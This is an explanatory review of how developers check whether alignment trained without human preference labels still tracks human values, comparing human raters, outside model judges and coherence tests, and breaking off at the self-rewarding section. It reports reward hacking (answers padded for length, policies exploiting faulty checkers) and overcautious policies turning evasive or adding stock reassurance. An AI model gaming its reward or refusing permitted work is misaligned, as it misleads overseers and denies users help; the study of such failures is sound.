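# Checking that alignment without human preference labels still tracks human values

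## Training signals without human labels and what there is to check

In practice, aligning a language model means training it to behave as people want: to be helpful and honest and to avoid harm. The usual method relies on preference labels, which record which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. These labels are expensive and slow to collect, and on hard tasks annotators cannot always tell which response is better. Researchers have therefore looked for training signals that models can produce themselves. Some methods now use these signals without any human preference labels for the quality being trained, or any model fitted to such labels. This saves labour but removes the step at which human judgment entered training, so developers need another way to check that the model still behaves as people want. Researchers disagree about which ways are good enough.

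### How training on human preferences works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the best-known version of the method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the pretrained model learned to imitate those answers. The model then produced several answers to each prompt in a new set, and the contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer (nine answers give 36 pairs).

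A second model, called the preference model or reward model, learns from these pairs to give any response a single score. It rests on an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained, known as the policy, answers new prompts. The preference model scores the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model that learned from the example answers. Many developers now use a shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO). As Song (2026) describes in *Alignment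 Tuning for Large Language Models*, DPO skips the separate preference model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

No person reviews the model's outputs during the reinforcement learning itself. The preference model replaces the annotators, and its only information about their preferences comes from their labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes removing those labels as a substitution, in which a model's probability of preferring A to B replaces the human probability. The rest of the training process can stay the same, which makes the substitution easy but also means that nothing in the training loop would detect a poor substitute.

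### What replaces the labels

The best-known replacement for human labels is AI feedback guided by written principles. A language model reads two responses along with a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful one, and its choice becomes the label. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless this way. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

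A model can also score its own responses. Self-rewarding language models write several answers to a prompt, grade them, and train to prefer the best answer over the worst. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, had the model write the prompts too. The model takes on a persona, asks one question in that role, writes two answers and ranks them.

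Contrasting prompts produce a pair without asking for a verdict. The model answers a question once under an instruction to follow strict ethical guidelines and once under an instruction to disregard them, and the first answer counts as preferred. Sampling is random, so the first answer is sometimes the worse one. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, therefore also scored each pair by how much more probable each answer is under the good instruction $p_+$ than under the bad one $p_-$:

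$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) made similar pairs from a "helpful" and a "harmful" agent and used them to shift the model's internal activations as it answers, with no further training. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) used an existing example answer as the preferred response and the model's own answers that least resemble it as the rejected ones.

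Coherence methods start from unlabelled examples. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for the set of labels that are mutually predictable and logically consistent according to the model, and training then uses those labels as if people had supplied them.

Finally, the reward can be a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both kinds. In majority voting, the model answers one question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This suits mathematics better than advice or essays, where two good responses rarely match. Both kinds of reward can become worse measures of correctness as training continues.

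### Where people still come in

"Label-free" training can still depend on human input. Bai and colleagues removed the human labels for harmlessness but kept those for helpfulness. They started from a model already trained on human feedback, used prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke bad behaviour from a model, and wrote roughly ten principles themselves, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way. Yang and colleagues class this kind of AI feedback as human-grounded evaluation because its criteria still come from people. They put rewards based on confidence, agreement, stored references or observable outcomes in a separate category, one step further from human supervision.

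Example answers can reintroduce human preferences without anyone noticing. In one experiment, the self-contrast method used responses that annotators had chosen in a human preference dataset as its example answers. Although nobody labelled the new pairs, each one included a response that annotators had already chosen.

The starting model matters most when checking the result. Yin and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat models already tuned to follow instructions. If such a model ranks its own answers much as people would, it may be repeating what it learned from earlier human feedback. Success with such a model is little evidence of whether the signal would work on a model without that training. Adila and colleagues offer a cleaner test in this respect, because their base models were neither aligned nor instruction-tuned.

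### Three separate questions

The claim that a label-free method "matches human preferences" can mean that its feedback agrees with people's judgments on a fixed set of response pairs, that people prefer what the trained model writes, or that either result persists as training continues. Evidence for one of these is often presented as if it also established the others.

Label agreement measures the first. Given $D$ pairs that people have already judged, it is the share on which the feedback picks the response people picked:

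$$\text{label agreement} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}[\text{feedback's choice}_i = \text{people's choice}_i]$$

Lee and colleagues call this quantity "AI Labeler Alignment". Random guessing scores 50%. The realistic maximum is well below 100% because people also disagree with each other. The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time.

Answering the second question requires a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. A win rate of 50% means that neither model has the edge. The figure means little unless the opponent and the judge are named. Yin and colleagues report that training raised one model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 38.1% to 66.0%, with GPT-4-Turbo also serving as the judge.

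Where many models meet in pairs, researchers often convert win rates into Elo scores, a scale borrowed from chess. If models A and B have Elo scores $E_A$ and $E_B$, then

$$\text{win rate of A over B} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Equal Elo scores give an expected win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so an Elo score of 1,200 can't be interpreted on its own. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula but uses different units. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) equates one point of preference-model score with roughly 174 Elo points.

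A preference model's accuracy on fixed pairs is only moderate evidence that training against it will produce a good policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten preference models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the true human standard and trained policies against the other nine. Higher accuracy on fixed pairs was associated with better policies (a rank correlation of 0.75 when the policy picked the best-scoring of several answers, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning), but preference models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. The models' errors came from random flips, so consistently biased feedback might weaken this association further. Benchmark accuracy may also mislead because, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the preference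 model scores only the current policy's responses during training, and these may look quite unlike the benchmark pairs.

The third question arises because the policy keeps changing. Label agreement and win rate are each measured at a single point, and a result from early in training may not hold later. In the helpful-and-harmless study, the preference model's scores were well calibrated on ordinary responses, but significant failures appeared once reinforcement learning had pushed the scores much higher.

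### Why 80% agreement can mean two things

A hypothetical example shows how much results on the three questions can differ. It has 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer. People chose the longer answer in 500 pairs and the shorter in the other 500, so length as such does not matter to them. Two sources of feedback label the same pairs, and each agrees with people's choices on 800 of them.

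| Feedback | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Label agreement | Share of labels favouring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors all favour length | 0 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 80% | 70% |
| Errors fall at random | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 50% |

If a preference model's only input were which answer was longer, training on the first set of labels would teach it to rate longer answers about 147 Elo points higher than shorter ones. Training on the second set would teach it to rate both the same.

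Now suppose the 200 one-sided errors fell on close calls, as they would if the feedback scored true quality plus a small bonus for length. Adding a needless paragraph to an answer would lower its quality slightly but raise its score. The policy can do this on every prompt, and reinforcement learning will train it to. People may like the trained model's answers better at first, since the feedback also rewards real quality, and then like them less as the padding grows. Agreement on the original 1,000 pairs would still be 80%, but it would be lower on pairs drawn from the trained policy, because padding is so common in its answers.

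When label errors are random, no feature of an answer makes a mistake in its favour more likely, so the policy still does best by writing what people prefer. But the signal is weaker, because the better answer in a pair is labelled as better 80% of the time and as worse 20% of the time, a margin of 0.6 instead of the 1 that perfect labels would give. For close calls, the same precision takes nearly three times as many labels.

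Experiments support this contrast, though the most direct ones concern right and wrong answers rather than preferences. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left final performance about the same. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stalled below its normal level, and when the word was "python", performance ended close to zero. The overall error rate did not predict the outcome, and training could collapse even when false acceptances were very rare at the start. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude from 58 studies that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They add that random errors can also lower final accuracy when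 the training budget is fixed.

Preference models tolerate random errors fairly well too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting a random quarter of the labels lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 0.843 to 0.804. However, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that ordinary training does not remove consistent errors.

Length is a realistic example. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that when preference models were confidently wrong, they were following a rule of thumb that tracks length in the vast majority of cases. In *RRM* (2024), policies trained on an ordinary preference model wrote longer answers than policies trained on a corrected one, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) was still measuring and correcting the bias. Using human labels doesn't prevent it. Lee and colleagues saw answers get longer under both human and AI feedback, although after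 correcting for length, both kinds of policy still beat a baseline model fine-tuned without any preference feedback.

### Positions on how to check

Proposals for checking label-free training differ over whose judgment should count. Some require human judgment. Evaluators compare the trained model's responses with a rival's, and developers keep these held-out comparisons away from both training and the choice of which model to release. Other proposals allow a model judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses, as long as it is separate from the judge that supplied the training signal. Supporters of coherence rely on the model's own judgment. They argue that a pretrained model already has a usable concept of what people find better, and that labels that are consistent with one another will track it. Other proposals combine these checks, for example by having a model judge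 every response and people re-judge a sample to estimate the model's errors.

A coherence test checks labels, so it provides direct evidence on the first of the three questions but only indirect evidence on the second. Comparisons by people or a separate judge can address the second question directly, and can also address the third if someone repeats them during training.

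## The case for asking people

Held-out human comparisons are the only check whose errors don't come from a model, provided that the raters aren't consulting a chatbot. When a model supplies the training signal, the policy learns that model's mistakes along with its good judgments. A second model used as a check may miss the same mistakes, because it may have learned from similar text or from the first model's outputs. A coherence test depends on the trained model's own concepts. People make mistakes too, but they are well placed to object to a habit that models reward and people dislike.

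Human judgments and AI feedback can still share errors, though, even when they come from separate sources. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined about 900 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. A rule that always picked the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. AI feedback can also favour longer answers, so a human test that doesn't control for length could repeat the bias it is supposed to catch.

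Human comparisons also test the trained policy's responses, but many studies use human judgments only to test the feedback it was trained on. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained preference models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter chat model. These models picked the response people preferred in about 82% of test pairs. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) similarly measures how often model judges give the higher score to the response people preferred.

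Such figures can be a poor guide to the policy that comes out of training. Lee and colleagues found that preference models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on all three of their tasks (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, for example). But people liked the resulting policies about equally on two tasks, and on the third they rated the policy trained on AI labels as harmless more often. Lee and colleagues also compared preference models trained on two sets of AI labels for summaries, and the more accurate model (77.9% against 74.2%) produced the worse policy. They concluded that the real test of a preference model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the policy.

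### A protocol for human comparisons

Developers set aside the prompts for the held-out comparisons before training starts. For their dialogue tasks, Lee and colleagues split the existing test sets, keeping two-thirds for decisions during development and one-third for the final evaluation. They chose which version of each policy to evaluate based on its reward, its win rate according to a model judge and a dozen or so of its responses, without using the final raters' verdicts. Test prompts can also leak into training through public datasets. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, checked 12,999 training prompts against five benchmarks and removed 27 that overlapped.

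Developers also have to choose what to compare the trained policy against. If people prefer it to the model it started from, training helped. To find out what they gave up by not using human preference labels, developers need to compare it with a second policy that starts from the same model and learns from the same prompts with the same algorithm, but whose reward comes from those labels.

Raters then see the two responses in random order, without the models' names. They may still be able to tell the models apart, because trained models develop verbal habits. Chang and colleagues found that their policy opened 27.1% of its responses with "Certainly!" and its rival opened 35.2% with "Sure!", so they deleted these openers before raters saw the responses. Lee and colleagues removed stray full stops and spaces from the ends of summaries. They suspected that these were a sign of reward hacking,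 in which a policy raises its score without improving its answers. Cleaning the responses helps raters concentrate on content, but it can hide a flaw that training introduced, so developers who do it should report separately how often the flaw occurred.

What else the raters can see also matters. *COPE* (2026) trains a model to adapt to individual users, using a simulated user that scores responses against written criteria. Its human annotator saw the user's details and the two responses but not the criteria or the scores. By contrast, the annotator in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saw a reference answer and the titles of the criteria used to score responses. That annotator agreed with the model judge on 69 of the 72 pairs where neither declared a tie, but some of this agreement may come from both following the same criteria.

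Developers should also decide how to count ties before they see any results. COPE's annotator preferred its responses 120 times, preferred the rival's 36 times and called 48 ties. The same judgments can produce four quite different headlines:

| How to count the 48 ties | COPE's score |
|---|---|
| Count only outright wins | 59% |
| Give half a point for each tie | 71% |
| Leave ties out | 77% |
| Count ties as successes ("at least as good") | 82% |

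Counting a tie as half a point for each model is the easiest rule to interpret, because two equally good models then score 50% each. *RARE* (2026) used this rule and told raters to declare a tie only when they could not distinguish overall quality. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Lee and colleagues instead had raters rank the responses without ties, which forces a choice even when people see no difference.

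Because results can change during training, people need to judge several checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way). *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), which concerns training with a preference model, is a partial example. Two of its authors judged 200 comparisons drawn from every checkpoint of a run, and the policy won 70.0% and 71.5% of them. Pooling the checkpoints gives an average over the whole run, so a late decline could easily go unnoticed. Detecting one requires enough comparisons at each checkpoint to estimate a separate win rate.

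Length needs its own correction. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance that raters prefer policy A's response from the ratio $\ell$ of its length to the length of policy B's response:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\ell)}}$$

The data determine $a$ and $b$. Setting $\ell = 1$ gives an estimate of the win rate for responses of equal length. Lee and colleagues call this method imperfect, since it assumes that the curve describes the effect of length correctly. It may also subtract real quality, because a longer summary sometimes covers more of what matters. They suggest that it would be better to train the policies to write responses of similar length. Where that is impractical, reporting both raw and corrected figures lets readers see how much the win rate depends on length.

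Finally, raters should judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, since clear instructions for breaking into a house are helpful to the person asking but harmful to someone else. The two may also need different rating formats. Lee and colleagues found that many pairs of responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank, so their raters marked each response on its own as harmless or harmful. The share marked harmless was the policy's "harmless rate". Raters also need instructions for handling refusals, as the first large study of this kind showed.

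### Constitutional AI and its changed instructions

Bai and colleagues built their assistant in two stages. In the first, a model trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a written principle. A pretrained model then learned from the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model estimated the probability that each answer was the less harmful of the two, under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. A preference model learned from 182,831 such AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing.

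For comparison, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on human labels for helpfulness alone and another on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which two models answered each message and the worker chose the better answer. The workers wrote the test prompts as they went, which kept the prompts fresh. Bai and colleagues computed Elo scores from 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 snapshots of the models.

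The policies trained on AI labels were the most harmless, followed by the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the model trained only on rewritten answers, and the policy trained only on helpfulness labels. The AI-labelled policies lost little helpfulness, and at any given level of helpfulness they were less harmful than the policies trained on human labels. Step-by-step reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

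Training for too long produced different problems. The policy became overly harsh when responding to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance to most of its answers, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Pairwise ratings could easily miss the reassurance, because it is a fault only when it appears in nearly every answer. Reading a batch of responses from the same policy is therefore a useful addition to the protocol. Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses and by using many principles instead of one. In the step-by-step variant, the feedback model's label probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%, which kept the policy from learning more extreme responses.

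The comparison with human labels has a serious confound. Bai and colleagues told their raters that when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the question to one that evaded it. The workers who had earlier produced the human harmlessness labels had no such instruction, so they probably favored replies like "I can't answer that", which are perfectly harmless. The baseline policy trained on those labels learned to evade sensitive questions, and the new raters marked it down for doing so. The new raters also came from the company Surge AI, while the earlier labels came mainly from workers on Upwork and MTurk.

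Bai and colleagues acknowledge the change and suspect that it explains why the baseline's harmlessness score fell late in training. They also trained another model on human ratings of harm, from 0 to 4, and used it to score responses to 64 held-out prompts. By this measure, the baseline kept getting less harmful throughout training, which supports their explanation. Another difference is that the policies trained on AI labels started from the model that had learned from rewritten answers, while the baselines started from a pretrained model.

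The study therefore can't isolate the effect of replacing human harmlessness labels with AI ones. That would require collecting new human labels under the new instructions. The study does support the narrower conclusion that people judged the policy more harmless than the model it started from, even though the policy was trained without human harmlessness labels and almost never evaded a question.

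In a follow-up study, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) removed the human helpfulness labels too. They trained a preference model on 97,706 AI comparisons based on the idea of doing what is best for humanity, then used it to train a policy, starting from a model that already had some training on human helpfulness labels. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the policy became steadily less helpful. After 250 steps it was as harmless as a policy trained in the original way, but it then grew evasive, which lowered its harmlessness score because raters were again told to penalize evasion. The automatic harm score, which had no such rule, kept improving and ranked this policy the most harmless of the three in the study, so anyone relying on that score alone at the end of training would have picked the worst policy. A second policy, whose preference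 model also learned from human helpfulness labels, did not become evasive.

### AI feedback and human feedback side by side

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 language models by reinforcement learning, once with a preference model trained on human labels and once with one trained on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. The labelling model had learned to follow instructions but had no previous reinforcement learning. Both policies started from the same supervised baseline, a model trained on example answers without preference labels. People ranked responses from the baseline and both policies on the summary and helpful-dialogue tasks. The whole study collected about 2,000 sets of responses, each judged by three raters.

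The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy named, with the length-corrected figure in brackets. Some rows cover two further experiments in which a small model supplied the feedback.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against supervised baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human feedback against supervised baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
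| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| Same-size AI labeller against supervised baseline | 68% (59%) | not tested |
| Direct AI scores against supervised baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |

Neither head-to-head result differs significantly from 50%. This is good evidence against a large gap between the two kinds of feedback, but it does not prove that there is no gap. Lee and colleagues also asked people to rank 70 pairs of summaries separately for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and again found no significant difference. When Lee and colleagues read summaries themselves, they thought the policy trained on human feedback sometimes invented details, while the one trained on AI feedback was sometimes less fluent.

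Length accounts for much of the improvement in summaries. The two trained policies wrote summaries averaging 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and correcting for length removed more than half of each policy's lead. The correction affected both policies about equally, so it casts more doubt on the size of their improvement over the baseline than on the conclusion that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy showed a meaningful gain once Lee and colleagues had corrected for length. They might have reported a success for AI feedback if they hadn't made that correction, or blamed AI feedback for the failure if they hadn't had a policy trained on human labels for comparison.

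On the harmless dialogue task, raters judged 88% of the responses from the policy trained on AI feedback to be harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human feedback and 64% from the baseline. Correcting for length widened the gap slightly, to 91%, 78% and 64%. But raters on this task judged only harm, and a policy can score well on harmlessness by refusing to answer. These figures would be more convincing with helpfulness ratings for the same responses.

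The experiment with the same-size labeller is the most direct evidence on whether a model can improve without help from a stronger one. The AI labels for summaries came from a model no larger than the policy. Its labels agreed with people's only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest model, yet the trained policy's win rate over the baseline fell only from 71% to 68%, which was not a significant drop. One possible explanation is that many of the small model's errors came from the order in which it saw the responses. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, the model chose the same position both times in 56% of cases. They averaged its judgments over both orders, which should turn much of this bias into less damaging random noise.

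In the last experiment, a small model scored responses during reinforcement learning, with no preference model in between. On helpful dialogue, the scoring model was an exact copy of the policy before this training, and the trained policy still won 66% of comparisons against it.

Constitutional AI and Lee and colleagues' study showed that people can prefer a policy trained on AI feedback and that AI feedback can sometimes match human feedback. But both used models far weaker than those of 2026, and a weaker policy may be less able to find and exploit flaws in its feedback. Finding out whether these results hold for a current model and a current label-free method requires a new comparison.

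### Human tests of recent methods

Such comparisons appear to be rare, but several papers from 2026 include human tests of policies trained with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to score responses. Not all of these methods are strictly label-free, since people may help to write or validate the criteria, but they carry the same risk that the policy has only learned to score well with a model judge. Besides COPE and the study of small judges, these papers include *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), on writing fiction, *RAR^2* (2026), on questions from the benchmarks HealthBench and PRBench, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on writing research reports.

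| Study | Opponent | Pairs and raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Starting model | 500 per rater, three professional annotators | Preferred in 70.5% |
| *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Starting model | 100 pairs, one annotator | 72 wins, 13 ties, 6 losses, 9 unsure |
| *RAR^2*, HealthBench | Another rubric-trained policy | 100 pairs, experts | 72 wins, 19 ties, 9 losses |
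| *RAR^2*, PRBench | Another rubric-trained policy | 100 pairs, experts | 79 wins, 3 ties, 18 losses |
| *COPE* | Another personalisation method | 204 pairs, one annotator | 120 wins, 48 ties, 36 losses |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Another rubric-trained policy | 30 pairs, three evaluators each | 12 wins, 10 ties, 8 losses |

Most of these margins are large enough to show that people could see the improvement too, although 12 wins against 8 losses is weak evidence of any difference. But a rubric-trained policy that beats its starting model, or another rubric-trained policy, might still lose to one trained on human preference labels.

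Weng and colleagues' method fits the definition of label-free training more closely. GPT-5 writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a second model writes small programs to check explicit requirements such as word counts. A third model scores each response against the rubric and for overall quality. The method uses no preference labels, reference answers or trained preference model. In 150 blinded pairs, the majority of three human annotators preferred the trained policy to its starting model in 50.7% of cases and the starting model in 8.7%. A panel of model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% and the starting model in 13.3%. People left many more pairs undecided, but among the pairs each panel decided, both favoured the trained policy at similar rates (85% for people and 83% for models). The annotators were non-experts from the team's own organisation, and Weng and colleagues describe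 the exercise as only a diagnostic.

Chang and colleagues came closest to the full protocol, because they compared their policy with one trained using a preference model built on preference data. Their own reward was the overlap in wording between a response and a reference answer. Both policies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. Their method still relied on some human input, since humans wrote about 45% of the reference answers in the pool from which the training examples came.

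Two annotators compared 120 blinded pairs of outputs in random order, with ties allowed. Both were co-authors, but neither had helped set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. One judged the word-overlap policy at least as good as its rival in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two policies are comparable, but these figures include ties as successes for the word-overlap policy. The second annotator preferred the rival in the remaining 47.5% of pairs, so if that annotator called more than 5% of pairs ties, the rival won more often. Both annotators expressed a preference in only 63 pairs, and their agreement on those was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

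## The case for an outside model as judge

Most human evaluations of recent methods cover about 200 pairs of outputs or fewer. A model from outside the training process can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, with the same instructions each time.

Using a model as judge can save a great deal of human time. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. At that rate, judging one model on the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, would take more than 800 hours. Ordinary chat responses are quicker to read, but collecting enough votes still takes time. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took four months to gather 2,038 votes from 779 users on data-analysis reports.

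An outside model also costs little enough to test every checkpoint, which few developers can afford to do with human judges. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's responses to 253 prompts with those of the previous checkpoint.

Developers can also rerun a model judge. When Bai and colleagues changed their raters' instructions, for example, a model judge could have re-scored the old responses under the new instructions. But a judge that gives repeatable scores can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

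### How closely judges agree with people

The best-known evidence comes from the 2023 study that introduced the benchmark MT-Bench. It found that strong judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat. According to *MindTailor* (2026), people in that study agreed with each other about 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from this and later work that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other.

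Recent figures partly support that conclusion. *GDPval* trained a grader to imitate expert comparisons. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tested judgments of which argument is more persuasive, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored answers to business cases, and *MKA* (2026) checked professional work against pass/fail criteria.

| Study | What counts as agreement | Judge with people | People with each other |
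|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Preferring the same piece of work | 66% | 71% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Choosing the same argument | 72% (with the majority) | 56% (between two raters) |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *MKA* | Same pass/fail verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and placed 27 in its top tier because they agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. One of the 27 was an open model with only 20 billion parameters, so a good judge need not be expensive.

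A judge's disagreement with people can mean different things depending on how often people disagree with each other, even when the gap between the two rates looks similar. In *GDPval*, experts disagreed with each other 29% of the time and the grader disagreed with them 34% of the time, so much of the grader's disagreement may reflect questions on which experts differ anyway. In *MKA*, people disagreed with each other on only 0.2% of verdicts while the judge disagreed with them on 3.8%, so most of the judge's disagreements are probably mistakes.

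Comparing a judge with a majority vote also makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose each person independently picks the better response 80% of the time. Two people will then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority of three people is right about 90% of the time, so a fourth person of the same ability will agree with that majority about 74% of the time. A judge that is no better than one person would therefore appear to beat the rate of agreement between two people by six points.

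*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each human rater with the pooled ratings of the others, the same way the judge is compared with pooled ratings. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below human raters overall on this matched comparison. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* did better on a similar test. In 84.1% of comparisons, it agreed with the remaining raters at least as often as the person it replaced.

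Agreement also varies by task. In *DSArena*, three current judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) matched users' votes on 66% to 67% of 500 pairs. Each pair had only one human vote, so there is no human agreement rate to compare this with. The judges also ranked the 12 models differently from users, with rank correlations between 0.455 and 0.643, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

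Users more often chose reports with more figures, while the judges gave more weight to statistical checks. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, and users did so in 41%. The judges may have been right about the statistics, but they predicted users' choices poorly. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that, for advertisements inside chatbot responses, the majority vote of eight judges matched people's choices only about half the time, with ties allowed. Developers therefore need to measure how often judges agree with people on their own task, which they can do by having people re-judge a sample.

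### From verdicts to a win rate

In a typical evaluation, the policy and an opponent answer the same prompts. For each prompt, the judge receives the prompt, both responses labelled A and B, and instructions on what to look for. It picks the better response or gives a probability that one is better.

Judges often favour a response because of its position (position bias). Bao and colleagues measured a bias of 82.3% towards the first response when a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model compared helpful answers, and 37.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. If the policy's response always came first, a judge with this bias would often choose it when the two responses were similar in quality.

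Evaluators commonly handle position bias in two ways. Randomising the order of the responses spreads the bias across both models, so it adds noise without systematically helping either. Asking for a verdict in both orders takes twice as many judgements but shows which verdicts depend on position. If the judge picks response A in one order and response B in the other, the evaluator counts a tie. The tie rate then includes both pairs of equal quality and pairs on which the judge was unreliable.

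Correcting for the order in which the judge sees the responses can matter a great deal. Bao and colleagues had their model repeat each comparison, with each response appearing first equally often, and took the majority verdict. Without this vote, the accuracy of the preference model trained on the helpfulness labels fell from 80.0% to 64.8%.

The verdicts then give a win rate, often with ties counted as half. Standard benchmarks fix the prompts, the judge and usually the opponent, so that results from different papers are comparable. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, describe three of the most popular:

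| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | An earlier GPT-4 | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | None | Score from 1 to 10 |

GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for all three. In AlpacaEval 2.0 it is also the opponent, which creates a risk of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own or related models' outputs.

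### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan and colleagues' study shows both the strengths and weaknesses of this kind of check. They trained Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 3,200 example answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This produced the first model, $M_1$.

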